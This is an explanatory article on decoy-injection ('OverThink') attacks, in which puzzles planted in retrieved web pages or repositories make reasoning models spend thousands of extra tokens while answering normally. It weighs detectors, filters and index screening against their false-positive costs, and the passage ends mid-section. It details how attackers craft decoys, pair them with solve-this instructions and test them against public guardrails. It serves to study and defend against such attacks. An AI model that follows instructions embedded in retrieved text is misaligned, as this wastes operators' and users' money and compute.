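# Defences against injected decoy problems that make reasoning models overthink, and what filtering costs in accuracy

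## What are decoy-injection attacks, and what must a defence against them achieve?

A decoy-injection attack makes a language model waste computation on an irrelevant puzzle. The attacker plants the puzzle in a web page, document or code repository that the model later reads while answering a user's question. If the attack works, the model solves the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, uses many times the computation that the question needed, and then gives the user an ordinary, correct answer. The attack makes the reply slower and more expensive, but it doesn't leak data or produce harmful text.

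Kumar, Roh and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst introduced OverThink, the best-known form of the attack, in their February 2025 paper *OVERTHINK*. They revised the paper in 2026 with newer models and harder questions.

### Reasoning tokens and the bill

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out intermediate working in which it restates the problem, tries an approach, checks the result, backtracks and tries again. The tokens in this working are called reasoning tokens, and their number varies widely with the input. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands per request.

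Users rarely see any of this reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold the raw reasoning tokens and bill them as output. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company returns at most a summary, and it charges for the full reasoning even when it returns none of the text. Developers cannot turn reasoning off on several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

Output tokens also cost more than input tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5, and $15 and $60 for o1, the early reasoning model on which Kumar and colleagues ran many of their tests.

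The model provider sends that bill to whoever built the application. Kumar and colleagues assume that the application charges its users nothing or a flat fee, so its operator bears the cost. That described most products fairly in early 2025, but it fits less well now. GitHub (2026) announced that it had been absorbing much of the rising cost of its coding assistant, Copilot, and that from 1 June 2026 it would deduct usage from a monthly allowance of credits according to the tokens consumed. A decoy in a code repository can now use up part of a subscriber's allowance. This gives users a reason to notice the extra reasoning, which they lacked when they could not see it and someone else paid for it.

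Long reasoning also affects providers, because it ties up machines that other customers are waiting for. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that involved no attacker. When the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 launched, heavy traffic and reasoning that took more compute than expected together used up the available capacity and disrupted the service.

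### How a puzzle gets in front of the model

Many applications fetch outside text, such as search results, files or emails, and give it to the model with the user's question, rather than relying on what the model learned in training. This text is called retrieved context. For example, OpenAI's web search tool feeds search content to the model alongside the prompt, and OpenAI bills for that content.

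A model receives the user's question and a stranger's web page as one run of text, and nothing reliably separates the text it should obey from the text it should only consult. Someone who can edit the page can therefore try to steer the model. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the growing practice of letting models browse and act on unvetted web content. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers reports by Google and the security company Forcepoint, both of which describe real cases outside the laboratory. Google drew its cases from a store of two to three billion crawled pages a month.

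OverThink is a prompt injection attack designed to make a reasoning model think for longer without changing its answer, whereas most prompt injections aim to change what the model says or does. The attacker adds a decoy, a problem harmless in itself, to text that the model is likely to retrieve. A decoy may do little on its own, since reasoning models are fairly good at recognising that a stray puzzle is irrelevant to the question, so the attacker also adds an instruction that gives the model a reason to solve it. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that these models are trained to solve the problems and follow the instructions they come across unless a safety rule forbids it, and decoys such as Sudoku puzzles break no safety rule.

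In symbols, let *q* be the user's question, *z* the retrieved context and *z\** the same context with a decoy in it. Let R(*q*, *z*) be the number of reasoning tokens the model spends, and let *y* and *y\** be its answers without and with the decoy. The attacker wants two things at once:

R(*q*, *z\**) ≫ R(*q*, *z*)

*y\** ≈ *y*, with no trace of the decoy in *y\**

The attacker looks for the context that satisfies the second condition and has the largest expected R(*q*, *z\**). The ratio R(*q*, *z\**) / R(*q*, *z*) is the token multiple, which a defender wants to bring back to 1 without changing *y*. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals and only has to be able to query the target or a stand-in for it.

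### Why Sudoku costs more than olympiad mathematics

The number of reasoning tokens a decoy uses up depends heavily on the type of puzzle, and human intuition is a poor guide to which types use the most. Kumar and colleagues gave ten problems of each of six types to o1, the smaller o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and counted reasoning tokens. Sudoku averaged the most, at about 21,000, followed by Markov decision processes at about 14,900. A Markov decision process is a small model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards, and the task is to work out how much each state is worth. Problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which very few people can solve, averaged about 8,900, and a set of quantum problems averaged under 1,500.

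Sudoku and Markov decision processes may use more tokens than olympiad problems because they break into many small steps, each with a clear test of whether it is correct. Every digit in a Sudoku must agree with its row, column and box. A wrong digit may not show up until ten moves later, and the model then has to retrace its path. Each check uses tokens, and a failed check uses more. An olympiad problem depends on an idea, and a model that has found one, or believes it has, may have far less left to verify. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because Kumar and colleagues compared types of problem rather than varying only the number of checkable steps. A defender who searches for problems that look difficult would miss the ones that use the most tokens.

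### Two kinds of decoy

A context-agnostic decoy is a general block of text that the attacker can paste into any document, while a context-aware decoy is written for one document and tied to its facts.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate both attacks with a trick question, asking a model in what year the first human landed on Mars. Given a clean encyclopaedia article, the model spent 384 reasoning tokens and replied that nobody has landed there. For the context-agnostic attack, they put a Markov decision process unrelated to Mars ahead of the article and told the model to deal with it first, and the model spent 10,624 tokens. For the context-aware attack, the added text discussed simulations of Mars landings and presented a similar calculation as a way to get a simulation's result, and the model spent 5,888 tokens. Both times, it still answered that no human has been to Mars.

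The context-agnostic decoy is easy to spread because the attacker need not know what anyone will ask. The context-aware one takes work on each document and some knowledge of the likely question. In the first version of the paper, context-aware decoys had the smaller effect. Over five questions, o1's reasoning rose 2.3 times with them and 9.7 times with context-agnostic ones. The 2026 revision reverses the order, with context-aware decoys multiplying GPT-5's reasoning by about 24, against about 6 for context-agnostic ones. This is a problem for defenders because the decoy that adds more reasoning also reads more like the rest of the page. The September 2026 survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* still gives the older figure of 7.8 as the maximum for context-aware attacks.

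### How large the effect is

The larger experiments used context-agnostic decoys, nine models and three sets of questions. SQuAD pairs short questions with Wikipedia passages of roughly 120 tokens. FreshQA, the source of the Mars question, contains questions about facts that change at different speeds, including some questions that rest on a false premise. Its accompanying articles run to about 7,000 tokens. MuSR contains invented stories of around 1,000 tokens, from which the model must work out who committed a murder, where someone will look for an object, or how to assign people to tasks.

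| Question set | o1: reasoning tokens, clean → attacked | o1: accuracy | GPT-5: reasoning tokens, clean → attacked | GPT-5: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 100% → 100% | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 100% → 99% |
| FreshQA | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 91% → 95% | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 84% → 80% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 → 7,710 (6×) | 74% → 72% | 1,030 → 5,770 (6×) | 80% → 74% |
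| MuSR, object placement | 720 → 7,320 (10×) | 34% → 30% | 590 → 4,280 (7×) | 60% → 58% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 → 7,540 (6×) | 56% → 64% | 1,140 → 6,180 (5×) | 42% → 40% |

On o1, the decoy added between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens whatever the question set. The multiple reaches its headline figure of 46 on SQuAD because SQuAD questions are easy and the model hardly reasons about them without the decoy.

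The token multiple also doesn't translate directly into cost. At o1's listed prices, an average SQuAD query goes from about 1.4 cents to 46 cents, or 33 times as much. An average FreshQA query has a token multiple of 13, but its cost rises less than fourfold, from about 15 cents to 55, because reading the long article already cost 11 cents.

The attacks are less effective against some models on some material. Under attack, DeepSeek-R1 used 20 times its usual number of tokens on SQuAD, but at most about twice its usual number on the MuSR stories.

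Accuracy mostly holds up under attack, as the attacker intends. o1 scored four points higher on FreshQA when attacked, but that is a difference of four questions out of 100 and probably not meaningful. GPT-5 lost a little accuracy on all five rows. There are larger exceptions, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries.

### Attacks that raise the cost and attacks that spoil the answer

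That drop points to a related attack, reasoning distraction, in which the injected task pulls the model away from the question and also makes its answer worse. The two attacks can start from similar text, but distraction is easier to notice because wrong answers cause complaints and failed quality checks. An attack that only raises cost causes neither, so a team that monitors only accuracy may never find it.

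*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a more extreme attack, which keeps a model postponing its conclusion until it reaches its token limit and returns no answer. Zhang and colleagues distinguish overthinking, which is excessive but ends normally, from "unbounded drift", in which the model strays from the task or loses control over when to stop. They class slowdown through retrieved text as overthinking, but it fits this category imperfectly. Their definition also requires the extra text to stay relevant to the task, and reasoning about a decoy Markov decision process is irrelevant to a question about who has been to Mars.

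Who sends the text matters as much as what it does. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* also covers ReasoningBomb, an attack in the user's prompt that makes the model generate six to seven times the usual number of tokens. A provider can respond by throttling the account that sent it. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, covers this situation in its description of applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled queries. In a decoy injection, the account belongs to an innocent user who asked one normal question, so limiting the number of queries does not stop the attack.

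### Where a defence can act

In the Mars example, a crawler copies the article into a search index some time before anyone asks the question. The operator can screen documents at this point, before anyone can search them, which is called pre-retrieval filtering. Each document needs screening only once, however many queries follow, but the operator cannot judge its relevance to questions that have not been asked yet.

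Then the user asks a question, and the application fetches the article. Before passing it to the model, the application can run a detector, which flags or blocks a text without editing it. It can also run a filter, which removes the parts that seem unrelated to the question (post-retrieval filtering). Both defences can use the question, but they delay every query, including those with no attack. A filter can also delete the sentence that held the answer.

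The reasoning model comes next, and its developer can train it to treat retrieved text as reference material and never as a source of new tasks. People who build applications on a rented model can't control that training, but they can choose which model to rent.

Once the reasoning has begun, the system can cap it, run the model at a lower effort setting, or monitor the reasoning for signs of an unrelated problem. Monitoring is mostly left to providers, because Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning and OpenAI returns only summaries. Anyone can set a cap, but OpenAI warns that a request that reaches its limit mid-reasoning may return no visible answer, and the customer still pays for the tokens.

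The last chance to catch an attack is in the output. The token count is more useful for this than the answer, which the attacker designed to look normal. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response, so an operator can notice that a one-line question about Mars took 10,000 of them and remove the article containing the decoy from the index. The operator still pays for that query, but later users will not trigger the same decoy.

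### What a fair test has to measure

A low token multiple is little evidence by itself that a defence is useful, because deleting all retrieved text would stop every decoy but also make retrieval pointless.

The first measure of a defence is still the multiple, taken with the defence switched on. The denominator should be the ordinary query with neither attack nor defence, because otherwise a defence that made the model reason longer about everything would look better than it is. The defence's own computation should also be counted, since a filter built on a language model has to read the whole article before the reasoning model reads any of it.

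Tests of a defence should also report two accuracy figures. Accuracy under attack is the share of questions the model gets right when the decoy is present and the defence is on. Clean accuracy is the same share with the defence on and no decoy. Most queries are not attacked, so a drop in clean accuracy affects nearly every user. Clean accuracy is also the only way to tell whether a fall in accuracy under attack comes from the decoy or from the defence, but Kumar and colleagues' own test of a filter omits it.

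The choice of questions affects both figures. A model may have learned the answers to many SQuAD and FreshQA questions in training, so it can answer correctly even when a filter removes the relevant passage, and the test will not detect the harm. MuSR is a better test of whether a filter has kept what matters, because its murder mysteries are newly invented and a model cannot recall the culprit.

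Kumar and colleagues measure the attacker's second condition with a score called contextual correctness. A language model scores an answer 1 if it contains only claims that bear on the user's question, 0.5 if it mixes in material from the decoy, and 0 if it is about the decoy alone. The researchers also checked the results by hand. The score doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so a wrong answer still gets 1 if all its claims bear on the user's question.

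Detectors are also measured by their false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs they flag. Even a low rate matters because decoys are presumably rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 carries a decoy, and a detector catches every decoy but also flags 1% of harmless documents. It will flag about a hundred harmless documents for each decoy, and an application that blocks everything flagged will lose those harmless documents as sources.

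## Can a detector recognise a decoy?

A detector between retrieval and the reasoning model could block a poisoned page before the model uses any tokens on the decoy. But decoys are hard to recognise because they are ordinary exercises, which are common on the web.

### General guardrails

Many companies put a guardrail, a separate classifier, in front of a language model to block dangerous inputs. Kumar and colleagues tested three guardrails, Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, on context-agnostic decoys placed in MuSR stories. Llama Guard is an open model, built on Meta's Llama 2, that labels text safe or unsafe. The other two are industrial products. None of the three flagged the decoys, and the model's reasoning grew from 544 tokens to 3,710, the same increase as with no guardrail.

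Guardrails check for features of earlier attacks. Kumar and colleagues name two, arbitrary strings of characters and content that breaks a policy, and a decoy has neither. A Markov decision process problem, for example, is coursework in fluent English whose solution is a set of numbers. The planted text contains no instruction to insult anyone, reveal a password or send an email. At most, it calls for a trivial change to the wording of the reply.

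Llama Guard's failure is less surprising, since *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) classes it as a broad safety filter not optimised for prompt injection. Lakera is built partly to detect prompt injection, so its failure matters more.

The attack's design also stacks the odds against any guardrail the attacker can get hold of. Besides long reasoning and an unchanged answer, Kumar and colleagues give the attacker a further condition. If G is the guardrail's verdict on a text, the attacker wants

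G(*z\**) = G(*z*)

so that the poisoned context gets the same verdict as the clean one. Anyone can download Llama Guard, try a decoy on it and throw away the versions it catches. A detector that outsiders cannot query should hold up better, although Kumar and colleagues did not test one.

### Detectors built for overthinking attacks

*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors aimed specifically at inputs that exhaust a model's reasoning. In the paper's own attack, also called ReasoningBomb, one model writes short, natural-sounding puzzles that keep another model reasoning for a very long time. Liu and colleagues tested the detectors on these puzzles and on several older attacks, including OverThink's context-agnostic decoys. The target was Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba.

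They began with a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A language model that always assigns equal probability to *k* possible continuations has a perplexity of *k*. Random characters score higher than fluent prose. Liu and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and flagged any prompt that scored above the highest value they found in SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions.

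They also used GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, to judge inputs. They instructed it to flag unsolvable constraints, infinite loops, gibberish and hidden impossible requirements, and to pass legitimate questions, including mathematics, coding challenges and puzzles. An input counted as detected if either the perplexity filter or GPT-4o flagged it.

A second GPT-4o judge checked only the first 2,000 tokens of the target's output, because waiting for the reasoning to finish would save no computation. It looked for circular reasoning, contradictions and repetition without progress, and was instructed to treat productive reasoning as normal, however long. The full defence combined all the components and raised a flag if any one of them did.

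For harmless prompts, Liu and colleagues used 100 SimpleQA questions and the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for secondary-school students.

| Prompts | Mean output tokens | Flagged at input | Flagged at output | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (harmless) | 1,394 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (harmless) | 12,662 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
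| Engorgio | 199 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AutoDoS | 5,477 | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| CatAttack | 5,034 | 2.7% | 0% | 2.7% |
| OverThink, context-agnostic | 2,556 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Puzzles from an untrained reasoning model | 12,369 | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| ReasoningBomb | 19,698 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The input checks caught every Engorgio and AutoDoS example. Engorgio's prompts are gibberish, which a perplexity filter detects well, and AutoDoS's prompts are more than 5,000 tokens long. The checks missed most examples of CatAttack, which adds a short distracting trigger to a question, and nine in ten OverThink decoys. Liu and colleagues report only a combined rate for the two input checks, so it is unclear whether GPT-2 or GPT-4o caught the remaining OverThink decoys.

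I would expect GPT-4o to do poorly with those instructions. 

A decoy Markov decision process is a solvable mathematics problem with no loop or contradiction, so the judge's instructions were to pass it. The 10% figure therefore measures how well a judge finds impossible puzzles, and is weak evidence of how well a judge would find irrelevant ones if told to look for them. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a current model might do better even with the same instructions.

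The output judge has a similar weakness. A model working through a decoy makes steady progress, one state or one digit at a time, and the judge was told to treat that as normal. Adding the judge did not improve the defence against OverThink, and the combined rate stayed at 10%. The judge's own 2% rate is also hard to interpret, because the decoys had little effect on the target model, Qwen3-32B. That model averaged 2,556 tokens, with a large spread between runs, compared with 11,301 for GPT-5 under the same attack. Many of the outputs given to the judge probably showed no overthinking.

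The detector could not have identified the decoys by output length alone, because Qwen3-32B generated about five times as many tokens on the genuine AIME problems as on the OverThink decoys.

### How much the zero false positives are worth

The zeros in the harmless rows are weaker evidence than they appear. Liu and colleagues set the perplexity threshold at the SimpleQA maximum, so the filter could not have flagged any SimpleQA question, and only the 30 AIME problems test its false positive rate. When a detector flags none of *n* harmless texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 10% for the perplexity filter, based on the 30 AIME problems, and about 2.3% for the input judge, which passed all 130 prompts.

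The output judge's 1.1% on AIME matches one flagged response out of 90, if each of the 30 problems was run three times, as the attack prompts were. One flagged response is too few to estimate a rate from.

The two sets of questions also don't resemble retrieved text. An application that searches the web retrieves product pages, legal notices, source code, tables, recipes and unfinished forum threads. A filter that lets through short factual questions and competition problems may behave quite differently on a page of log files.

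### What changes when the puzzle is in a web page

In ReasoningBomb, the puzzle is the user's entire prompt, so a detector has no other request to compare it with. Some people type hard puzzles into chatbots because they want the answer. The detector would therefore have to infer the sender's motive, and a well-made puzzle gives almost no evidence of that.

A detector has more information when the decoy is in retrieved text, because it can check whether the puzzle is related to the rest of the page or to the user's question. It could also look for the instruction that comes with a decoy, which the attack seems to depend on. In one comparison, Kumar and colleagues used ReasoningBomb against o1 on FreshQA, where the user's question is unrelated to the puzzle, and mean reasoning rose from about 920 tokens to only 1,100. OverThink's decoys, which include such an instruction, raised it to 13,500.

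Other differences favour the attacker. Perplexity is averaged over the whole text, and a decoy is a small part of a long page. In the FreshQA tests, the decoy added about 330 tokens to articles of about 7,270, making it 4.3% of the combined text. If the decoy were ten times as perplexing as the article around it, the overall perplexity would rise by a factor of 10^0.043, or about 10%. Ordinary articles surely differ from each other by more than that.

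An operator could instead score the page's perplexity in short windows to help the decoy stand out, but every table, formula and block of code would stand out too, and the decoy still might not. A Sudoku grid consists of digits, and once a language model has picked up the pattern, it has about ten options for each one, so the grid can easily have lower perplexity than a paragraph of good prose. Perplexity is a sensible way to find gibberish, but not decoys written in plain English.

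Users are also less likely to notice a false positive when the detector filters retrieved pages instead of prompts. A user whose prompt gets blocked usually finds out and can rephrase it. When a detector drops a retrieved page, the model answers from whatever is left, and the user may never learn that the best source was missing.

### Looking for a puzzle that does not belong

Kumar and colleagues concede that their attack is easier to spot in its input than in its output. They suggest that a defence could look for decoy problems by checking whether a puzzle fits the otherwise harmless text around it. They expect this to work best on context-agnostic decoys, whose reusable templates make them easier to recognise. They give no detection rate or false positive rate for this method.

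Some of the reasoning traces that Kumar and colleagues publish provide some indirect evidence that a capable model can detect the mismatch. In one, a model given a murder mystery wrote that using a calculation to determine guilt seemed inappropriate, and that someone might be trying to manipulate it. In another, the model described the prompt as strange but solved the Markov decision process anyway. A model can evidently notice the oddity and still work through the decoy, which is an argument for assigning detection to a separate component that has no instruction to answer anything.

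Such a detector would have to decide whether each page contains a problem for the reader to solve, and whether that problem is out of place. It could compare the problem with the rest of the page or with the user's question, and the choice matters a good deal for pages with no injected decoy.

A detector that checks whether a problem is relevant can mistake a harmless one for a decoy. If a textbook chapter on probability ends with exercises, a detector that compares them with the rest of the page will pass them because they match the chapter. But if the user asked when the theory was first published, a detector that compares the exercises with the question will find a long, irrelevant problem, possibly under an instruction to solve it before going on, which is common in textbooks. A Sudoku next to the political news in a newspaper is a harder case because it is harmless but fails both comparisons.

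Programming forums are messier. People paste in whole assignments, answer a different question, or tell others to ignore the previous reply and run a command first. README files in code repositories consist largely of instructions, and Kumar and colleagues planted decoys in them when they attacked coding agents. A detector that treats commands and off-topic problems as suspicious would flag a lot of harmless text in these sources.

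Now suppose a student wants help with a question about Markov decision processes, problem 4 on a course page. The long calculation is now the task, and it justifies thousands of reasoning tokens. A detector that ignores the student's question might block the page the student needs. One that considers the question will pass the page, but probably also a decoy that someone has added as problem 5.

The context-aware decoy deliberately exploits this same weakness. In the Mars example, the planted text presents its calculation as a landing simulation, so it shares a topic with the article and a topical comparison does not flag it. The detector would need to recognise that an encyclopaedia article has no reason to make a fact about Mars depend on a calculation. That requires a judgement about how encyclopaedias work, which a strong language model may be able to make. Kumar and colleagues designed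 context-aware decoys to evade targeted defences, but they tested guardrails only on the context-agnostic ones.

Mismatch is also common on the web even without attacks. Kumar and colleagues point out that human readers would take a decoy for ordinary internet clutter, such as clickbait or text written to rank well in search results. If so, a detector that flags whatever doesn't belong will flag the clutter too. Because the detector passes or blocks whole pages, a stray advertisement could get an entire article blocked. Tools that cut out only the flagged passage try to avoid this.

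### Predicting long reasoning before it starts

A different kind of detector uses the reasoning model's internal state instead of the text. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that they could predict how long a model would reason from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a question. They recorded the activations at the point where reasoning begins and fitted a linear regression to predict the number of reasoning tokens. On mathematics problems, the correlation between predicted and actual lengths was above 0.8 for models of several sizes.

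The predictor also predicted markedly longer reasoning for everyday questions from the AlpacaEval set when they contained an overthinking attack than when they did not. In principle, an operator could use this prediction to send a suspicious query to a cheaper model before running the expensive one.

This signal is promising but not yet a detector. Sheng and colleagues show a difference between two groups of questions, but they set no threshold and report no detection rate or false positive rate. They describe the application as an outline that needs more work. The predictor also gives higher values for harder mathematics, as it should given its training. A high value predicts a lot of reasoning, whether the question is a decoy or a legitimate hard problem.

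Retrieval might offer a way around that, because an operator could run the predictor twice, once on the question alone and once with the retrieved page, and compare the results. A one-line question about Mars that is predicted to need 10,000 tokens only when a page is added is more suspicious than a hard question predicted to need that many on its own. But some pages make a question harder for good reasons, such as a MuSR story, without which the question cannot be attempted.

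A predictor of this kind adds little delay. Liu and colleagues built a comparable one for their own purposes, and it took about 0.2 milliseconds per query. On a model it had not been trained on, it picked which of two puzzles would take longer about 71% of the time. Access is a bigger problem, because only the provider or someone running an open model can see the activations. Sheng and colleagues also worked mainly with Qwen models, so their result may not carry over to others.

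### How often detectors flag harmless text

No one in this literature has measured how often a decoy detector would block legitimate puzzles. The most similar tools are prompt-injection detectors, and there is a fair amount of evidence on their errors.

The closest figure for the retrieval setting comes from *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), in which a layered defence wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved contexts. Most of the errors involved text that reads like instructions, such as technical documentation describing system commands. With all the defences on, the system kept 94.3% of its performance on ordinary tasks. The paper calls this acceptable for most applications, given the gain in security. That may be fair when the attack steals data, but the same loss of performance is much harder to justify when the attack costs the operator a few cents.

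Researchers call this failure over-defence and have a standard test for it. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), the paper that introduced the detector InjecGuard also contributed NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore" or "cancel". A detector that has learned to react to the words will flag these prompts. InjecGuard's developers tried to fix this by generating harmless training examples around the words that misled the classifier, so that it would learn to recognise a text's purpose.

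Later systems vary on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) splits NotInject by the number of trigger words in each prompt. Granite, one of the safety models it compares, flagged 1.77% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard went from 0% to 3.54%, and WildGuard from 0.88% to 2.65%. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged nothing, which is a perfect score. However, NotInject contains no attacks, so a model that never flags anything would also score perfectly, and detection has to be measured separately.

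A small addition to a detector can make it flag more harmless prompts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that one extra detection technique raised false positives on NotInject from three to thirteen, or from 0.9% to 3.8%. Adding a decoy check to an existing product would probably have a similar effect.

NotInject may also make detectors look better than they are. Shire and Kim note that its creators warned it could underestimate over-defence on realistic prompts from varied fields, because they built it by seeding prompts with trigger words. Shire and Kim's own benchmark includes harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections, and the results on these were much worse. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on test data resembling its training data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The same detector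 flagged about a third of the harmless prompts from the public collections.

Moving the threshold didn't solve this. Shire and Kim trained three detectors, each from five random starting points, and tried the full range of thresholds on them. No combination reached an F1 of at least 0.95 with no more than 10% false positives on the outside prompts. At the most favourable setting, the best detector still flagged about 23% of those prompts.

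They also tried extra training on harmless prompts that look like attacks. This almost eliminated false positives on lookalikes the researchers had put together themselves, but most of the false positives on outside prompts remained. Decoy detectors are likely to have the same problem. The natural approach is to write a few hundred honest exercises and train the detector to let them through, but it could then do very well on similar exercises while still blocking real course pages and forum threads.

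Some other errors in *PIDS-Bench* are also relevant to retrieval. One detector caught only 43.5% of attacks in code, though it caught nearly all of them elsewhere, and another flagged 25% of harmless legal text. Shire and Kim chose their prompts to provoke mistakes, so these figures don't estimate error rates in an ordinary application, but they are a reason to test a detector on the kind of text it will process.

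*Clouding the Mirror* (2026) is more encouraging. It studies language models that detect phishing websites, and adds defences against instructions hidden in the sites. Sufficiently capable models judged legitimate but obscure websites almost as well with stronger defences. Weaker models had more trouble telling malicious instructions from harmless oddities. The detectors that Shire and Kim trained themselves are small classifiers, so a strong language model could quite possibly avoid many of their mistakes, though it would cost far more to run.

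### Rare attacks and false alarms

How much over-blocking an operator can tolerate depends on how rare decoys are. Let *p* be the share of documents that carry a decoy, *d* the share of decoys the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate. The share of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the earlier example, one document in 10,000 contained a decoy and the detector had a 1% false positive rate. If the detector instead caught 95% of decoys, which would still be excellent by the standards of the tests above, it would flag an average of 0.95 poisoned documents and about 100 harmless ones in every 10,000, so about one flag in 106 would be correct.

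Catching more decoys hardly helps, since a detector that caught every one would still be right only once in 101 flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, matters much more, and it would have to fall to about one in 10,500 before half the flags were right. Shire and Kim cite earlier work that reaches the same conclusion for prompt injection in general, where harmless traffic also vastly outnumbers attacks. To show that *f* is this low by the 3/*n* rule, the detector would have to process more than 30,000 representative harmless documents without flagging any, and NotInject has only 339.

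False alarms also add up within a query. If an application fetches ten documents per question and each has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, nearly one question in ten loses at least one source, assuming the errors are independent.

The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, and it should be the share of *reads* that involve a decoy. An attacker who wants to run up a bill will choose pages that many people retrieve, so that share could be well above the share of documents. It would differ again for an operator under a deliberate campaign. If one read in 100 involved a decoy, about half of the same detector's flags would be correct.

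A second check on flagged documents could, in theory, greatly reduce false alarms. If a cheap classifier passed its 101 flags to a careful judge with the same error rates, and the two made mistakes independently, about one harmless document would remain flagged for every 0.9 poisoned ones. Their mistakes would probably overlap, since the newspaper Sudoku that the classifier wrongly flags is likely to be hard for the judge too. The operator can also send a flagged document to a cheaper model, or keep it in use while somebody reviews it, so that a false alarm does much less harm than if the document were blocked.

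A detector saves money only if it costs less to run than the extra reasoning it prevents. On FreshQA, the attack made GPT-5 spend about 3,050 extra reasoning tokens, which cost roughly 3 cents at $10 per million. A judge that charged GPT-5's input price of $1.25 per million would cost almost 1 cent to read the article. If it caught 95% of decoys, it would break even only when about a third of all articles contained one. Against o1, where the attack added about 40 cents, the break-even point is around 2.5%. These estimates leave out the value of a faster reply, and a small classifier would be far cheaper than this judge. Still, paying a large model to inspect every page on every query makes little financial sense against a purely financial attack. It would be much more economical for the operator to judge each page once and reuse the verdict for everyone who retrieves it.

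## Can poisoned documents be screened out before or during retrieval?

An operator who wants to judge each page only once has to screen it before it enters the search index. If a decoy gets through, the application can still catch it when ranking the retrieved passages and comparing them with one another. At both stages, the system keeps or drops a whole document or passage without editing it.

Most research on screening out poisoned documents concerns a different attack, corpus poisoning, in which someone plants documents in a collection to make the model give a false answer. The defences look for a false claim, or for several documents that support the same false claim, and a decoy problem need not involve either.

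### Before anyone asks a question

The simplest control is to limit who can add text. If a company indexes only its own manuals and lets only a few people edit them, outsiders have little opportunity to plant text. Many collections are far more open. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) lists public web pages, third-party crawlers and uploaded files among the sources that operators don't fully control, and it assumes that a defender cannot keep out every planted text. Its attack needs one passage of at most 100 words. An application that relies on another company's web search has even less control because it doesn't run the index.

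Operators can also check where a text came from. *ToxicRAG* (2026) lists tracing suspicious sources among the existing defences. A list of approved sites would keep out a page on a domain registered last week, but it would let through a decoy edited into a Wikipedia article. The operator could index only revisions that have stood for several days, which gives other editors time to remove vandalism. The index would then be slower to include recent facts, which are a main reason for using retrieval.

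A third option is to scan the stored collection. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It sorts the embeddings into clusters and removes documents too close to the centre of their cluster, because planted documents often share a template. If it compared short passages instead of whole pages, such a scan might catch a context-agnostic decoy pasted into a thousand pages, but it would also flag cookie notices and software licences. A context-aware decoy has no copies, so the scan would have nothing to match it with.

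*TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines checks made when a document enters the collection, when the application retrieves it, and when the model answers. On a collection of 2.68 million passages, the three checks together cut the success rate of a corpus-poisoning attack from 79% to 1%, though the attacker had not adapted to them.

In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to verify every document in advance because collections are large or keep changing. That seems too pessimistic for a fixed collection. If those 2.68 million passages average 130 tokens, a model priced at $1.25 per million input tokens could read them all for about $440. Each decoy adds roughly 3 cents of reasoning for GPT-5 on FreshQA, and at that rate the scan would pay for itself after preventing about 15,000 poisoned reads. However, a 1% false positive rate would flag nearly 27,000 harmless passages.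 Every edited page would also need another scan, so the objection holds for the live web.

### What relevance ranking lets through

When a question arrives, the retriever compares its embedding with that of each stored passage. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them:

score(*q*, *d*) = E(*q*) · E(*d*) / (‖E(*q*)‖ ‖E(*d*)‖)

Here E(*q*) is the embedding of the question and E(*d*) is the embedding of the passage. The application passes the highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, to the model.

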